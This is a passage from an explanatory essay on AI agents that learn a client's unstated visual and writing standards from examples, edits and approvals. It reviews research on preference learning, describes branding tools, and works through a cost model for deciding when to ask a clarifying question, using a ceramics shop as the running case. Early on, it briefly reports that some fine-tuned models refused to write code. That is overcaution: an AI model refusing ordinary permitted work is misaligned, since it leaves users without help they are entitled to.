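| Ordinary fine-tuning | 65.3% | 55.5% |
| GPT-4 with the examples in its prompt | 58.8% | 51.6% |
| GPT-4 with instructions the person wrote | not tested | 46.9% |
| GPT-4 with the task alone | 25.6% | 27.3% |

A handful of examples made a large difference, and most of DITTO's improvement from extra examples came with the first three. People got slightly worse results when they described their preferences in a prompt than when they supplied examples, although many were doctoral students used to prompting. This result fits Polanyi's account of tacit knowledge, but a gap of five points among 16 people is weak support for it.

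Fine-tuning may no longer work better than prompting. GPT-4 and the small Mistral model that the researchers fine-tuned are far behind current models, which are probably better at following examples. Fine-tuning also has drawbacks. Some of the fine-tuned models refused to write computer code, and the researchers had to switch off the extra training for unrelated tasks.

DITTO's invented rejections also carry a risk for a shop with little variety in its archive. They make up for a shortage of real ones, but the method treats every difference between the model's output and the client's work as a fault, including differences the client would accept. If someone adapted it to images and the example photos were all taken on one grey morning, it would train the model to avoid white backgrounds that the owner would have been happy with.

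### Predicting taste in images

For images, researchers have mostly tried to predict what a particular person will like. In the ViPer study, 20 people each commented on 8 to 20 pictures in varied styles, saying what they liked and disliked and why. A language model turned the comments into lists of attributes, and the researchers used both lists to steer an image generator:

$$\mathbf{p} = E(p) + \beta\big(E(VP_+) - E(VP_-)\big)$$

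$E$ turns words into numbers that the generator can use, $p$ is the prompt, $VP_+$ and $VP_-$ are the liked and disliked attributes, and $\beta$ sets the strength. Each person then ranked eight images made from the same prompt. People put their own personalised image first 86.1% of the time when the other seven were ordinary images and 65.4% of the time when the other seven were personalised for other people, compared with 12.5% by chance.

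The lower figure is better evidence of individual taste, because people may prefer an image with any distinctive style to a plain one. It is still high, but the styles were as different as surrealism and pixel art. A client's standards for mug photographs involve much smaller differences.

Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) ran a larger and harder test in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*. They collected about 70,000 ratings from some 200 people on 5,077 AI-made images and trained a model, PAMELA, to predict individual ratings. To predict a new person's ratings, it needs 15 images that person has rated. It averages the images' numerical descriptions, weighting higher-rated images more heavily, then finds the five most similar people in its training data and blends their profiles.

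For new people, PAMELA was right 66.3% of the time about which of two images they had rated higher. The best general model, which makes the same prediction for everyone, was right 64.3% of the time. On pairs where people disagreed, so that only knowledge of the individual could help, PAMELA's accuracy was 55.2%. Many of the errors came from pairs with similar ratings, and accuracy rose to nearly 80% when the researchers left those pairs out. But leaving them out helped the best general model almost as much, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well PAMELA captures personal taste.

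Maerten and colleagues also used PAMELA to improve image prompts for six people whose ratings it already had. Images tailored to the person judging them scored 1065 on the Elo scale used to rank chess players, compared with 1038 for images tailored to others and 1016 for images from the original prompt. The effect of personalization is real but small, since these scores imply that people would prefer their own version to someone else's about 54% of the time.

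Much higher figures usually come from tests on simulated users. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) reports around 90% accuracy in predicting choices between images. Each simulated user was a different weighting of a set of automatic image scores, and the method learned weights for scores of the same kind. A real person's taste may not be a weighted sum of those scores.

Two other systems try to write out a person's criteria before judging. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes a model that infers what a user looks for from pairs of preferred and non-preferred images, then judges new images by those criteria. *PreferThinker* (2025) describes a system that writes a profile of the user's likes and dislikes across five visual attributes, using a dataset built on synthetic profiles. Written criteria suit a commission because the client can correct them. But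 both systems need images the person didn't like, and an archive of approved work has none. An agent's builders should therefore keep rejected drafts.

A taste model that is right on 55% of disputed pairs might help rank the drafts for the ceramics shop, but it shouldn't determine which ones the owner sees.

### Carrying a style over to a new product

Suppose the shop starts selling linen aprons. The warm grey and the soft light carry over easily, but no earlier photograph shows how the owner would want cloth to hang. The agent has to keep the new images recognisably hers while making choices the archive doesn't cover.

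In *Creative Product Design under Brand Image Constraints* (November 2026), Onishi, Makino and colleagues at Toyota's central research laboratory studied this problem by having AI agents redesign 50 well-known products and brands, including cars, motorcycles, drinks, fictional characters and car makers' logos. One agent researches the product on the web and writes a report on its features, market, customers and main appeal. Another looks at 20 random photographs for inspiration and chooses a creative direction that suits the report. Then, for 15 rounds, a designer agent writes prompts for an image generator and a reviewer agent criticises the results.

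Onishi and colleagues scored creativity from 1 to 5, combining novelty and usefulness so that weakness in either lowered the score. For brand image, they measured whether the brand was recognisable, not whether the design followed the brand's rules. A separate AI model looked at each picture and tried to name the product or its maker, and the score was the share it got right. They argue that recognition matters more in practice because buyers see the product and not the rules.

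Without the research report and the chosen direction, the same loop of design and criticism scored higher on creativity (4.0 compared with 3.5), but the designs became much harder to recognise. Redesigns of fictional characters drifted further from the originals as the rounds went on. With the report and direction, the judge could still name eight of the ten character series at the end. The researchers removed parts of the system and found that the report accounted for most of the gain in recognition but reduced creativity somewhat. The creative direction added only small gains that could have been due to chance.

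This is good evidence that a written description can stop a style from drifting over many revisions, which is also a risk with monthly orders. It is weaker evidence about unstated standards, because no designer or customer judged the images and the image generator had probably seen most of these products in training.

Recognisability is a reasonable measure because a design can follow every written rule and still look wrong. But it would also pass a design that breaks a rule, such as a can with "Pepsi" on it in the wrong blue. Onishi and colleagues think that product names and lettering explain why every method scored well on drinks and logos. The measure also works only for famous brands, since no model could name the ceramics shop from a photograph of an apron.

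Lee and colleagues used a test that would suit an unknown client better. For each app screen, they checked whether the most similar other screen came from the same app. Their trained model got this right 96.7% of the time, compared with 77.0% for colour alone. Warm grey alone would therefore probably not make an image recognisable as the shop's.

The agent should also check each new image against the approved ones, but it may miss inconsistencies if it only looks. Sun and colleagues asked leading models to mark anything on a phone screen that broke the screen's own style. When a single icon was in the wrong style, the models found it only 5 to 19% of the time, and they reported faults on 18 to 62% of real screens that had none. Photographs may be easier to check, but the agent should still use a program to measure any standard that a program can measure, such as the background colour.

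### Claude Design and Pomelli

Companies already offer tools that learn a client's style from existing material. The instructions are fairly clear about what the tools take in and produce, but claims about how well the tools capture a brand are mostly advertising.

Claude Design is Anthropic's tool for making web pages, slides and other visual work. According to the help page *Set up your design system in Claude Design*, it accepts code, screenshots, existing design files, slide decks, documents, and separate items such as logos. From these, Claude produces a "design system" that typically contains a colour palette, fonts, reusable components such as buttons, and layout patterns. The client then creates a test project to check whether the result matches the brand, and can upload more material if it doesn't. Once someone publishes the system, the organisation's new projects use it by default.

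In the documented process, a person must therefore separate standards from accidents by looking at a trial result. The help page also advises including finished work, such as a landing page, because it conveys more of a brand's feel than a colour palette alone, which agrees with the research on examples. However, the listed contents suit screens and slides better than photographs, and they include no obvious place to record a dislike of hands. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Design*, advertises work that stays "on brand", which promises more than the help page does with its advice to test and try again.

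Google's Pomelli is aimed at small businesses like the ceramics shop. In *Create on-brand marketing content for your business with Pomelli*, Google product managers Adonai and Alessio (2025) explain that the user enters a website address and Pomelli builds a "Business DNA" profile of the site's tone of voice, fonts, images and colours. Pomelli then suggests campaigns and makes the posts and adverts, which the user can edit. Adonai and Alessio say that it can understand a business's "unique brand identity", but they give no measurements and call the tool an early experiment.

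Google has since extended Pomelli to product photography. *Create studio-quality marketing assets with Photoshoot in Pomelli* (Adonai, 2026) describes a feature that uses the same profile to turn a simple product photo into a studio shot, which is close to what the shop orders every month. The owner's website is a convenient source for the profile because she chose everything on it, but it contains nothing she rejected. The later Pomelli Agent also accepts documents, product portfolios and photos, according to MENA TECH's *Google launches Pomelli Agent to streamline brand identity and website development*. The owner could use an upload to tell the agent about the hands, but only if she already knew she disliked them.

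## Learning from edits, rejections and approvals

An archive of approved work rarely shows what a client dislikes, but her reactions to new work can. She may edit an image, reject it, approve it or say nothing, and the agent should draw a different conclusion from each.

An edit shows what the client changed and where, but not why. A rejection without a comment shows only that something failed. If the owner of the ceramics shop rejects a photograph of a mug, the fault could be the glaze colour, the background, the angle or the hand holding it. Silence is harder to interpret. She may like the images, she may have skimmed all forty before a craft fair, or she may have stopped sending corrections because the last few changed nothing. The agent can sometimes find out by comparing its files with the pictures on her website. She has been fixing the work herself if she keeps publishing the images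 with a crop she never mentioned.

Edits take a client longer than verdicts, but they seem to carry more information. In *Improving User Interface Generation Models from Designer Feedback* (Wu, Swearngin and colleagues, 2025), 21 professional designers responded to AI-made screens in four ways, for about ten minutes each. Six researchers then chose the better screen from each of a set of pairs, without knowing which one the designer's feedback favoured. Where designers had only commented, a language model produced the improved screen from their comments.

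| Designer's response | Number collected | Researchers agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the better of two screens | 1,063 | 49.2% |
| Written comments | 152 | 57.3% |
| Comments attached to marks on the screen | 181 | 63.6% |
| Revising the screen directly | 64 | 76.1% |

The comparison is biased towards revisions, because each repaired screen appeared beside its faulty original, while designers ranked pairs of screens that were both passable. Agreement with outsiders also measures shared standards rather than individual taste. A client who edits a picture to remove a hand may be improving it only for herself, but the agent still needs to learn from that edit.

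Even so, when Wu and colleagues trained models on each kind of feedback, the marked-up screens improved the models most and the rankings made them worse, although there were nearly six times as many rankings. Marking the screen also let designers write half as much per comment and make more comments. An agent could similarly let the owner circle part of a photograph and type a few words.

### PRELUDE and CIPHER

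Much of the research on learning from edits starts from Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*. They introduced PRELUDE, a framework in which an agent infers a description of the client's preferences from past edits, and CIPHER, an algorithm that does this. They measured success by edit cost, the amount of change a client makes to delivered work. Over $T$ rounds, the cumulative edit cost is

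$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_{\text{edit}}(y_t, y'_t)$$

where $y_t$ is the text the agent delivers in round $t$, $y'_t$ is the text after the client's edits, and $\Delta_{\text{edit}}$ is the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other. The count is in tokens, the words and pieces of words that a language model handles. A text the client leaves alone costs nothing.

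In each round, CIPHER goes through five steps:

1. It finds the past tasks most similar to the new one and retrieves the preference it inferred for each. If it retrieves several, a language model merges them into one description.
2. The agent writes a draft, with that description in its prompt.
3. The client edits the draft, and the algorithm records the cost.
4. If the cost is above a small tolerance, a language model puts into words the preference that best explains the edit. Otherwise CIPHER keeps the description it used for the draft.
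5. It stores the description together with the task.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER for 200 rounds on summarising documents and 200 on writing emails from notes. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and played the client, whose hidden preferences depended on the document's source, such as preferring bullet points for encyclopedia pages and a tweet with emojis for scientific abstracts. The agent was never told the source. The table gives total edit costs, averaged over three runs. The versions that retrieved past examples retrieved five.

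| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One preference, inferred from the first rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One preference, inferred again each round from all edits | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits in the prompt | 38,560 | 32,405 |
| Similar past edits, with the preference reasoned out first | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 10,058 |
| The true preference in the prompt | 6,573 | 1,851 |

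CIPHER reduced the editing needed by about a third for summaries and about two thirds for emails, and a version that matched tasks differently reduced it by 73% for emails. The remaining editing was still about five times what was needed when the agent knew the true preference. For summaries, methods that inferred a single preference for all documents did worse than not learning at all. A shop owner with different standards for product shots and for her "about" page could have the same problem with an agent that keeps one list of rules.

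The tests with people were small. Seven evaluators, by majority vote, preferred CIPHER's summary to the strongest competing method's in 11 of 15 pairs. Three people also edited 20 summaries and left 60% of CIPHER's untouched, compared with 77% of those written from the true preference. But these editors were applying a preference the researchers had given them, not their own.

Step 4 of CIPHER is a weakness for commissioned work because it treats an unedited draft as support for the description used to produce it. That is reasonable with a simulated client that checks every draft. But if an owner hastily approves forty thumbnails at once, CIPHER would count each approval as evidence of what she wants. An agent should record such images as "not contradicted" and wait for a clearer sign.

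Editing effort also has to be measured differently for pictures. A client can warm a grey background by moving one slider, which changes most of the pixels, but may need ten minutes to paint a finger out of a mug handle, which changes few. The number of operations the client performs, or the time they take, would probably be a better measure of the trouble the agent caused than the number of changed pixels.

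### Checking an inferred preference

Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) raise several objections to PRELUDE in *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples*, work done partly at Apple. A draft that the client leaves alone may satisfy all her preferences or only about two thirds of them, and the agent can't tell which. The draft also influences her, so she ends up with a corrected version of the agent's text rather than the text she would have written. And edit distance is noisy, since it varies a lot between drafts written from the same description.

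Their own method, PROSE, learns from texts the person wrote independently. A language model attempts the same task using its current description of the person's style, compares its attempt with the person's text, revises the description and tries again, up to five times. PROSE then splits the description into parts, such as "use emojis", scores how well the person's other relevant texts support each part, and drops the weakly supported ones.

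In tests with GPT-4o playing the person, the researchers scored how well the writing fitted the hidden preferences. On a scale where 0% is writing with no knowledge of those preferences and 100% is writing with the true ones, CIPHER reached about 40% and PROSE about 73%. A one-step method equivalent to CIPHER reached 61% with PROSE's prompts, so better-worded prompts accounted for about 21 points of the gain. Putting the person's texts in the prompt reached 84%, and adding PROSE's description raised this to 88%. Sixteen human judges preferred the combination to the texts alone 69% of the time. These results are another reason for an agent to keep approved images beside its written notes.

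Checking each rule against several texts added less than two points. It removed rules that came from a single passage, such as "include personal details about characters", but these had little effect on later writing. A false rule could matter more for the shop, where "no hands" would exclude every picture that shows hands.

The owner doesn't take her own version of each photograph, so the agent can't copy PROSE directly. It can still test an explanation of her edit by applying it to the original image and comparing the result with her version. If "crop tighter" would have left two fingers on the mug handle but her version has none, that explanation is incomplete.

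### Edits as training data

An agent's builders can also use edits to train the model. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, point out that one edit supplies three kinds of training signal. The edited text is a demonstration of what the model could learn to produce. The edit also shows a preference, because the client evidently liked the edited text better than the original. The size of the edit measures how much the client changed, which the model could learn to reduce.

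These uses rest on different assumptions about the client, so the researchers simulated two types. Both would prefer the same final text, but a strong user corrects every departure from the hidden preferences, while a weak user corrects only a random selection each time, as a busy client might. The researchers logged 20,000 edited summaries and 10,000 edited emails from each type, trained a small model on them, and tested it on 200 new tasks with a strong user. The table gives the average amount of editing relative to draft length, so lower is better.

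| Use of the edits | Summaries, strong | Summaries, weak | Emails, strong | Emails, weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| Preferences | 1.08 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Both in one model | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.49 |
| Choosing among the trained models | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.37 |

Training on demonstrations helped with summaries when the logged edits were thorough, but hardly at all when they were partial, because the model learned to imitate half-corrected text. Training on preferences assumes only that an edit is an improvement, and it worked better with partial edits. No method was best in every setting. The method in the last row tries out the trained models during the new tasks and shifts towards whichever has the lowest edit cost. Its worst result was better than the worst result of any other method,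 but only very slightly. Misra and colleagues used edit cost only to choose between models, because they found it too difficult to train a model on it directly.

Most clients probably resemble the weak user. If an owner crops a hand out of a picture, that doesn't mean she approves of the slightly blue glaze in it, so the agent should treat her version as better than the original but not as perfect.

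The amount of data is a bigger obstacle. At 480 images a year, the shop would need more than twenty years to produce 10,000 edits, even if the owner edited every image. An agency could pool edits from many clients, but that would average out much of the owner's taste.

### Studies with images and real people

Most of this evidence comes from studies of text in which language models played the clients. Misra and colleagues ran no human study. Human clients may get tired, change their minds or approve work without looking at it, which a simulated client with a fixed list of preferences does not do.

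Work on images has concentrated on retouching photographs. PerTouch (Chang, Duan and colleagues, 2025) is an agent that adjusts the colourfulness, contrast, colour temperature and brightness of a whole photograph or one part of it. When the user confirms a result, the agent stores the final settings with a description of the scene and starts from them when a similar scene comes up. Fifty volunteers compared its results on 30 photographs with those of four other systems, and most of them chose PerTouch nearly half the time. However, the volunteers judged the whole system, and the researchers measured the effect of removing other components but not the memory, so it is unclear whether the stored settings captured anyone's taste.

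*RefRetouch* (2026) describes a system that learns a retouching style from a few pairs of images, each showing a photograph before and after editing. For a new photograph, it retrieves the pairs that look most similar and needs no retraining. An agent could store the shop's corrections the same way, pairing each delivered image with the owner's edited version, to preserve details nobody has put into words.

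The evidence from real people over several sessions comes from work other than creative commissions. In *MultiSessionCollab* (2026), people used an agent for three sessions of coding or mixed tasks and gave it higher ratings when it remembered their preferences. The researchers had assigned some of those preferences. A study of paying clients who order images month after month would be much more informative about commissions.

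### The cropped hand

Suppose the shop's March order includes a photograph of a hand holding a green mug. The owner crops out the hand and publishes the rest. At least three explanations fit:

- She doesn't want hands in product photographs.
- She wanted the mug to fill more of the frame, and the hand happened to be at the edge.
- She disliked this hand, perhaps for its chipped nail varnish, and would accept another.

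The edit contains some clues. If she cut just past the fingertips and left wide margins on the other sides, she probably wanted to remove the hand. If she trimmed all four sides, she more likely wanted a tighter crop. A wide, shallow result would suggest a fourth explanation, that she was fitting the picture to her banner. Suppose the clues are mixed and leave the three listed explanations equally likely.

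In April, the agent keeps its usual loose crop and leaves hands out, which is safe because hand-free pictures are acceptable under all three explanations. We assume an 80% chance that the owner trims some of the images if she wants tighter crops, and a 10% chance if she doesn't. She trims none of them.

In May, the agent delivers two versions of three different mugs, one with a hand and one without, using a different hand each time. Assume that an owner who dislikes hands picks the hand-free version 95% of the time and that any other owner picks either version equally often. Bayes' rule then gives these probabilities:

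| Evidence so far | No hands | Tighter crop | This hand only |
|---|---|---|---|
| March: she crops out the hand | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| April: she leaves the loose crops alone | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| May, if she picks no hands all three times | 0.85 | 0.03 | 0.12 |
| May, if she picks one hand and two without | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

Freely choosing one photograph with a hand is stronger evidence of the owner's taste than refusing one, because an owner who dislikes hands would seldom choose such a photograph, while an indifferent owner would often pass one over. The calculation treats the May choices as independent, which overstates the evidence if she made all three in one sitting.

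Even three choices of a photograph without hands don't show that she would reject every photograph with them. She may only have liked the plainer version better. The agent could record "prefers product shots without hands" and keep the March crop and the May pairs as evidence. If she had simply rejected the March photograph, the glaze or the background could also have been the reason, and two orders would probably not have been enough to tell which.

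### How a stored record goes wrong

An agent can store a preference correctly and still apply it in the wrong place. The owner may want no hands in product shots but plenty of them on a page about how she throws a pot. Lu, Wu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *PairPref* on eight models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, using everyday requests rather than creative work. They wrote 1,227 pairs of situations in which the user's preference and request stayed the same but the preference suited only one situation. The models applied the preference in both situations in 71 to 92% of pairs and handled both properly in at most 18%.

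In one case, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee had just enough credit for the house coffee from the self-service urn. Claude Opus 5 sensibly recommended the house coffee when choosing from prepared replies, but when it wrote its own answer, it told the user to skip the urn and go to another shop later. The test excludes answers that hedge between the two situations, and an AI model did the scoring, but the gap between chosen and written answers is too large for those details to explain. A stricter instruction helped models choose among prepared replies, but they still overused preferences in answers they wrote themselves.

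Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026) found in *BenchPreS* that models which followed preferences more faithfully also applied them more often where they didn't belong. *RLVF* (2024) had already proposed a training method to stop models from applying a piece of feedback to unrelated requests. A simpler precaution is to record where each correction came from. *Promptile* (2026) describes a system that lowers the priority of a stored preference in situations where the user keeps removing it, without deleting it elsewhere.

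Clients' tastes also change. *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) simulated tasks in which the right approach reversed partway through. After the reversal, an agent that kept adding records without retiring any succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory and 95% for the paper's own method. That method treats a new rule as a hypothesis until several observations support it, then activates it, and revokes it if recent evidence contradicts it. Revoked rules stay in an archive so the agent can restore them. In these simulations, each record had a clear label showing what it was about. A real agent would first have to recognise that "make it cosier" and "warm grey" concern the same background.

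Retiring a rule too quickly is also a mistake. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) reports that 77% of 1,554 tracked interests kept recurring, while others faded or came in short bursts. If the owner asks for dark backgrounds in December, the agent can't yet know whether she has tired of grey or just wants a different look for her Christmas products. It should follow the request, note the date and the product range, and leave the grey rule in place for January. If the change lasts, the agent has to drop the old rule. In *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), 16 of the 25 mistaken recommendations examined came from preferences the agent should have dropped.

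Several people may approve work for the same client. Suppose the shop hires a marketing manager who likes hands because they show scale. CIPHER stores a task and a preference but not who made the edit, so the owner and the manager would look like one client who keeps changing her mind. The agent should record who made each correction and, if it can find out, who has the final say. It should also separate the complaint from the remedy. Wu and colleagues describe a checkout page on which shoppers can't easily find the total. Two designers might agree on that fault, but one might fix it with colour and the other with empty space. The owner and the manager might likewise agree that a mug looks too large and disagree only about using a hand to show its size.

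An agent can also turn a single correction into a rule that is too broad. *DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that organises university seminars. In the paper's worked example, a professor asks to speak over Zoom, the organiser replies "Zoom is allowed", and the agent adds a standing rule for every speaker who asks. This saves a question next time, but the organiser may have made an exception for one busy professor. The equivalent for the shop would be a permanent ban on hands after the March crop. An agent should treat a rule based on one correction as a hypothesis and note the case it came from.

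### A written record or a changed model

Gao and colleagues prefer a written record to fine-tuning because training a separate model for every client is expensive and can undo safety behaviour that the developer tested before release. The client can also read and correct a written preference, whereas she can't inspect a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to find out why hands have disappeared from her photographs.

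Long and colleagues offer some evidence that people use this. Ten participants organised simulated seminars on two consecutive days with an agent that turned their edits into written policies and email templates. Their average rating of the effort fell from 3.20 to 1.88 out of 7, though the drop could be chance ($p = 0.054$), and practice may explain part of it. Two organisers then used the system for three real events. One preferred the editable policies to AI tools that hide their reasoning.

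Changing the weights has an advantage when a preference is hard to describe, because the model learns from the work itself. But the shop has too few edits for the methods that Misra and colleagues tested, and its owner would have to pay for more training each time her taste changed. For a single small client, a written record with the relevant images attached is the better choice. It might look like this after the May order:

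| Standard | Applies to | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm grey background | Product shots | Three separate shoots; the owner replaced a white background | Active |
| Prefers no hands | Product shots; unknown for other pages | One crop in March; three choices in May | Active |
| Soft shadows | Product shots | Approved in bulk, never edited | Hypothesis |
| Dark background | December gift range | The owner's written request | Ended in January |

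The owner should be able to view and edit this table and delete lines from it. *TransMem* (2026) recommends such controls because long-lived memories can contain sensitive information, go out of date or be open to manipulation. Keeping a separate record for each client also makes leaks between clients easier to prevent. For a monthly review, the agent can show the owner only the lines that changed, each with the image that prompted the change.

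## When to ask and when to infer

A good record settles many points before an order starts, but not all. When the shop adds linen aprons, or the record lists a standard only as a hypothesis, the agent can ask the owner or act on its best guess. Asking takes some of her time and can delay the work, but a wrong guess can mean remaking forty images.

### The basic rule

The choice depends on the value of information, which is the expected gain from knowing an answer before acting. Suppose an inference is right with probability $p$, a mistake costs $L$ and a question costs $c$. An agent that acts on the inference loses $(1-p)L$ on average. An agent that asks pays $c$, and if the answer is always right it loses nothing more. So it should ask when

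$$(1-p)L > c, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < 1-\frac{c}{L}$$

For software assistants, this reasoning goes back to 1999, when Microsoft researcher Eric Horvitz argued that a program unsure of its user's goal should compare the expected value of acting, asking and doing nothing. He also complained of "poor guessing about the goals and needs of users", a phrase that *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) quotes to argue for clarifying questions.

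Suppose a question costs the owner of the ceramics shop 10 dollars, counting her time, the interruption and the delay. If redoing forty images costs 200 dollars, the threshold is $1 - 10/200 = 0.95$, and the agent should ask unless it is more than 95% sure. If the question affects only one image, which costs 5 dollars to redo, the agent should always infer, because even a certain mistake costs less than asking.

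In this rule, $p$ is the chance that the owner will accept the result, which can be higher than the chance that the agent has understood her. After three independent grey shoots, there is still a 6% chance that she accepts any light background. If she does, she will accept warm grey too, so the agent has no reason to ask.

Mistakes can also differ in cost. After three shoots without hands, the agent put the chance of "never hands" at only 0.33. Adding hands to the new pictures would still risk $0.33 \times 200 = 66$ dollars. Leaving them out risks nothing, provided that an owner who doesn't object to hands won't miss them either. The agent should therefore leave them out without asking, even though she probably has no objection. In general, it should find the option with the smallest expected loss and ask only if that loss is greater than the cost of the question:

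$$\min_a \sum_s P(s)\,L(a,s) > c$$

Here $P(s)$ is the probability that the owner has preference $s$, and $L(a,s)$ is the cost of delivering option $a$ to an owner with that preference. The aprons are a good case for asking. If the owner is equally likely to want them worn by a model or laid flat, and would reject the other version, either option has an expected loss of 100 dollars.

### Unreliable answers and false confidence

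So far the calculation assumes that the owner answers correctly. Suppose there are two possibilities and her answer is right with probability $r$, independently of the agent's own evidence. If $r$ is lower than $p$, an answer that contradicts the inference isn't strong enough to overturn it, so the question is worth nothing. If $r$ is higher, the agent should follow the answer, which raises its chance of being right from $p$ to $r$. It should then ask when

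$$(r-p)L > c$$

For forty images, asking is worthwhile only if her answer is more than five percentage points more reliable than the agent's guess. It probably will be if the agent asks which products are in the spring range. But if she describes her grey correctly only four times in five, the agent should ask for a description only when it is less than 75% sure of its guess.

Some answers contain almost no information. *Turning Intent into Specifications* (Wang, Han and colleagues) gives an example from software, in which an agent asks a user about "CI/CD pipeline integration" (automatic testing and release of code) and the user replies, "I don't think I use any of those things." The agent learns only that it asked the wrong person or used the wrong words.

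The agent's estimate of $p$ can be wrong too. An agent is well calibrated if, for example, about 95% of the inferences it rates at 95% are right. Suppose an overconfident agent rates its inferences at 97% when only 80% are right. It goes ahead with the forty images and loses 40 dollars on average, when a reliable answer would have cost 10. An underconfident agent makes the opposite error, rating its inferences at 80% when 97% are right. It pays 10 dollars for a question when guessing would have cost 6 on average. Overconfidence wastes 30 dollars in this example and underconfidence wastes 4, so an agent that doubts its own estimates should lean towards asking about large orders.

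It can also check those estimates by writing down a probability each time it infers something and later counting how many of the inferences the owner corrected. It should count only inferences about images she clearly looked at.

### How long an answer stays useful

An answer about a house standard can be useful for years, so it may be worth more than its benefit to a single order. But if the client would have corrected the first mistake anyway, the agent would have learned the standard then, and asking prevents only that mistake.

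Suppose the shop orders a five-dollar image every month and the agent's inference has an even chance of being right. In any month with a wrong image, the owner corrects the agent with probability $d$, after which it stops making the mistake. The expected loss over $N$ months without a question is

$$(1-p)L \times \frac{1-(1-d)^N}{d}$$

| Chance of a correction in a month with a mistake | Expected loss over a year, in dollars | Worth a ten-dollar question? |
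|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.50 | No |
| 50% | 5.00 | No |
| 20% | 11.64 | Yes |
| 0% | 30.00 | Yes |

When $d$ is zero, as with the owner who crops out the hands herself each month and never mentions it, the loss is twelve times the monthly figure. Asking is therefore most useful with clients who seldom comment, although they may also be the least willing to answer.

By this calculation, asking about lasting standards is most worthwhile in the first few orders, when the answers can benefit the most future work. The agent should count only the months in which it expects a standard to last, which is a reason not to ask about this year's Christmas background as if the answer would hold for good.

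### Between asking and guessing

The agent can do something less disruptive than stopping to ask, such as telling the owner what it is assuming and carrying on, or showing her one finished image before making the other thirty-nine. The best choice depends on how sure the agent is of what she wants and how well she can answer questions about it.

Suppose there are two possible looks for the forty images, and a full mistake still costs 200 dollars. A note stating the agent's assumption costs 2 dollars of the owner's time to read, and if the assumption is wrong, she has a 50% chance of catching it in time to prevent the mistake. A question costs 10 dollars of her time, and her description is right 80% of the time. A sample also costs 10 dollars of her time, plus 5 dollars to remake it if she rejects it, but she judges it correctly 98% of the time because she can see it. The table gives the expected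 total cost in dollars.

| Action | Agent is 60% sure | Agent is 97% sure |
|---|---|---|
| Guess without telling her | 80 | 6 |
| State the assumption and proceed | 42 | 5 |
| Ask and wait for a description | 50 | 16 |
| Show one sample first | 16 | 14 |

The figures are invented, but the pattern should hold for many visual standards. A sample is a good choice when the agent is unsure and the client recognises what she wants better than she describes it. If her answers were completely reliable, a question would cost only 10 dollars and the sample would be a waste. A note is enough when the agent is nearly sure, if the client reads it. She probably won't catch half of the mistakes if the note is at the bottom of a long delivery message.

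Saving up questions lowers the cost of each one, because much of the cost comes from interrupting the owner. Suppose a message costs her 8 dollars plus 2 for each question in it. Five questions cost 50 dollars if sent separately and 18 if sent together. Saving them up also makes smaller questions worth asking. If a five-dollar image has an even chance of being wrong, the expected loss is 2.50 dollars, which is too little to justify a separate 10-dollar message but enough to justify adding a 2-dollar question to one the agent is already sending.

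OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company wants its models to behave, gives an example that combines these options. A user asks the assistant to plan and book a business trip to London. The assistant lists what it intends to do, including non-stop flights, a 4,000-dollar limit and a 24-hour deadline, and asks for corrections before it books anything. The user can approve the whole list without answering a question about each item. A plan can also allow corrections during the work. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, GPT-5.4 Thinking became able in March 2026 to show its plan at the start, so that users can redirect it before it finishes.

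The agent can also make its mistakes easier to fix. If it keeps each pot on a separate layer from the background, it can change the background grey in forty finished images in seconds, and $L$ for that standard falls to almost nothing. It can then act on a weaker inference about the background than about the camera angle, which it can't change without remaking the image.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

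Developers have written down how they want their models to make this choice, without giving a number like 0.95. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and the company uses it in training. Anthropic wants Claude to attend to a user's "background desiderata", defined as "implicit standards and preferences a response should conform to". These include standards that users might not mention even if asked about their final goals. For example, a programmer probably doesn't want Claude to switch to another programming language. Background desiderata are very close to unstated standards, and the concept allows for a client who can't list her own.

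The document tells Claude to look for the most plausible interpretation of a request without assuming too much about what the user "really" wants, and to ask when there is "genuine ambiguity". It also says that asking unnecessary clarifying questions on simple agentic tasks makes Claude more annoying and less useful. Claude has to judge which ambiguities are genuine and which questions are necessary. Askell and colleagues generally prefer judgment to strict rules because rules often fail to anticipate every situation, but they think firm rules make more sense when errors would have severe consequences.

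That flexibility is reasonable for a model that does everything from poetry to accounting. But "genuine ambiguity" refers to the agent's uncertainty, not the cost of a mistake. An agent that is 90% sure what the owner means might not consider her request ambiguous. It should still ask before making forty images, because the expected loss from going ahead without asking is 20 dollars and the question costs 10.

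OpenAI's guidance takes more account of potential losses. If a user's intent is unclear, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess if it can", stating its assumptions and asking questions "as appropriate". A photograph with no hands in it is a safe guess. When the model acts as an agent, OpenAI wants it to limit the expected irreversible losses from a misunderstanding. This is a version of $(1-p)L$ for irreversible mistakes, but OpenAI sets no figure for the burden of asking a question.

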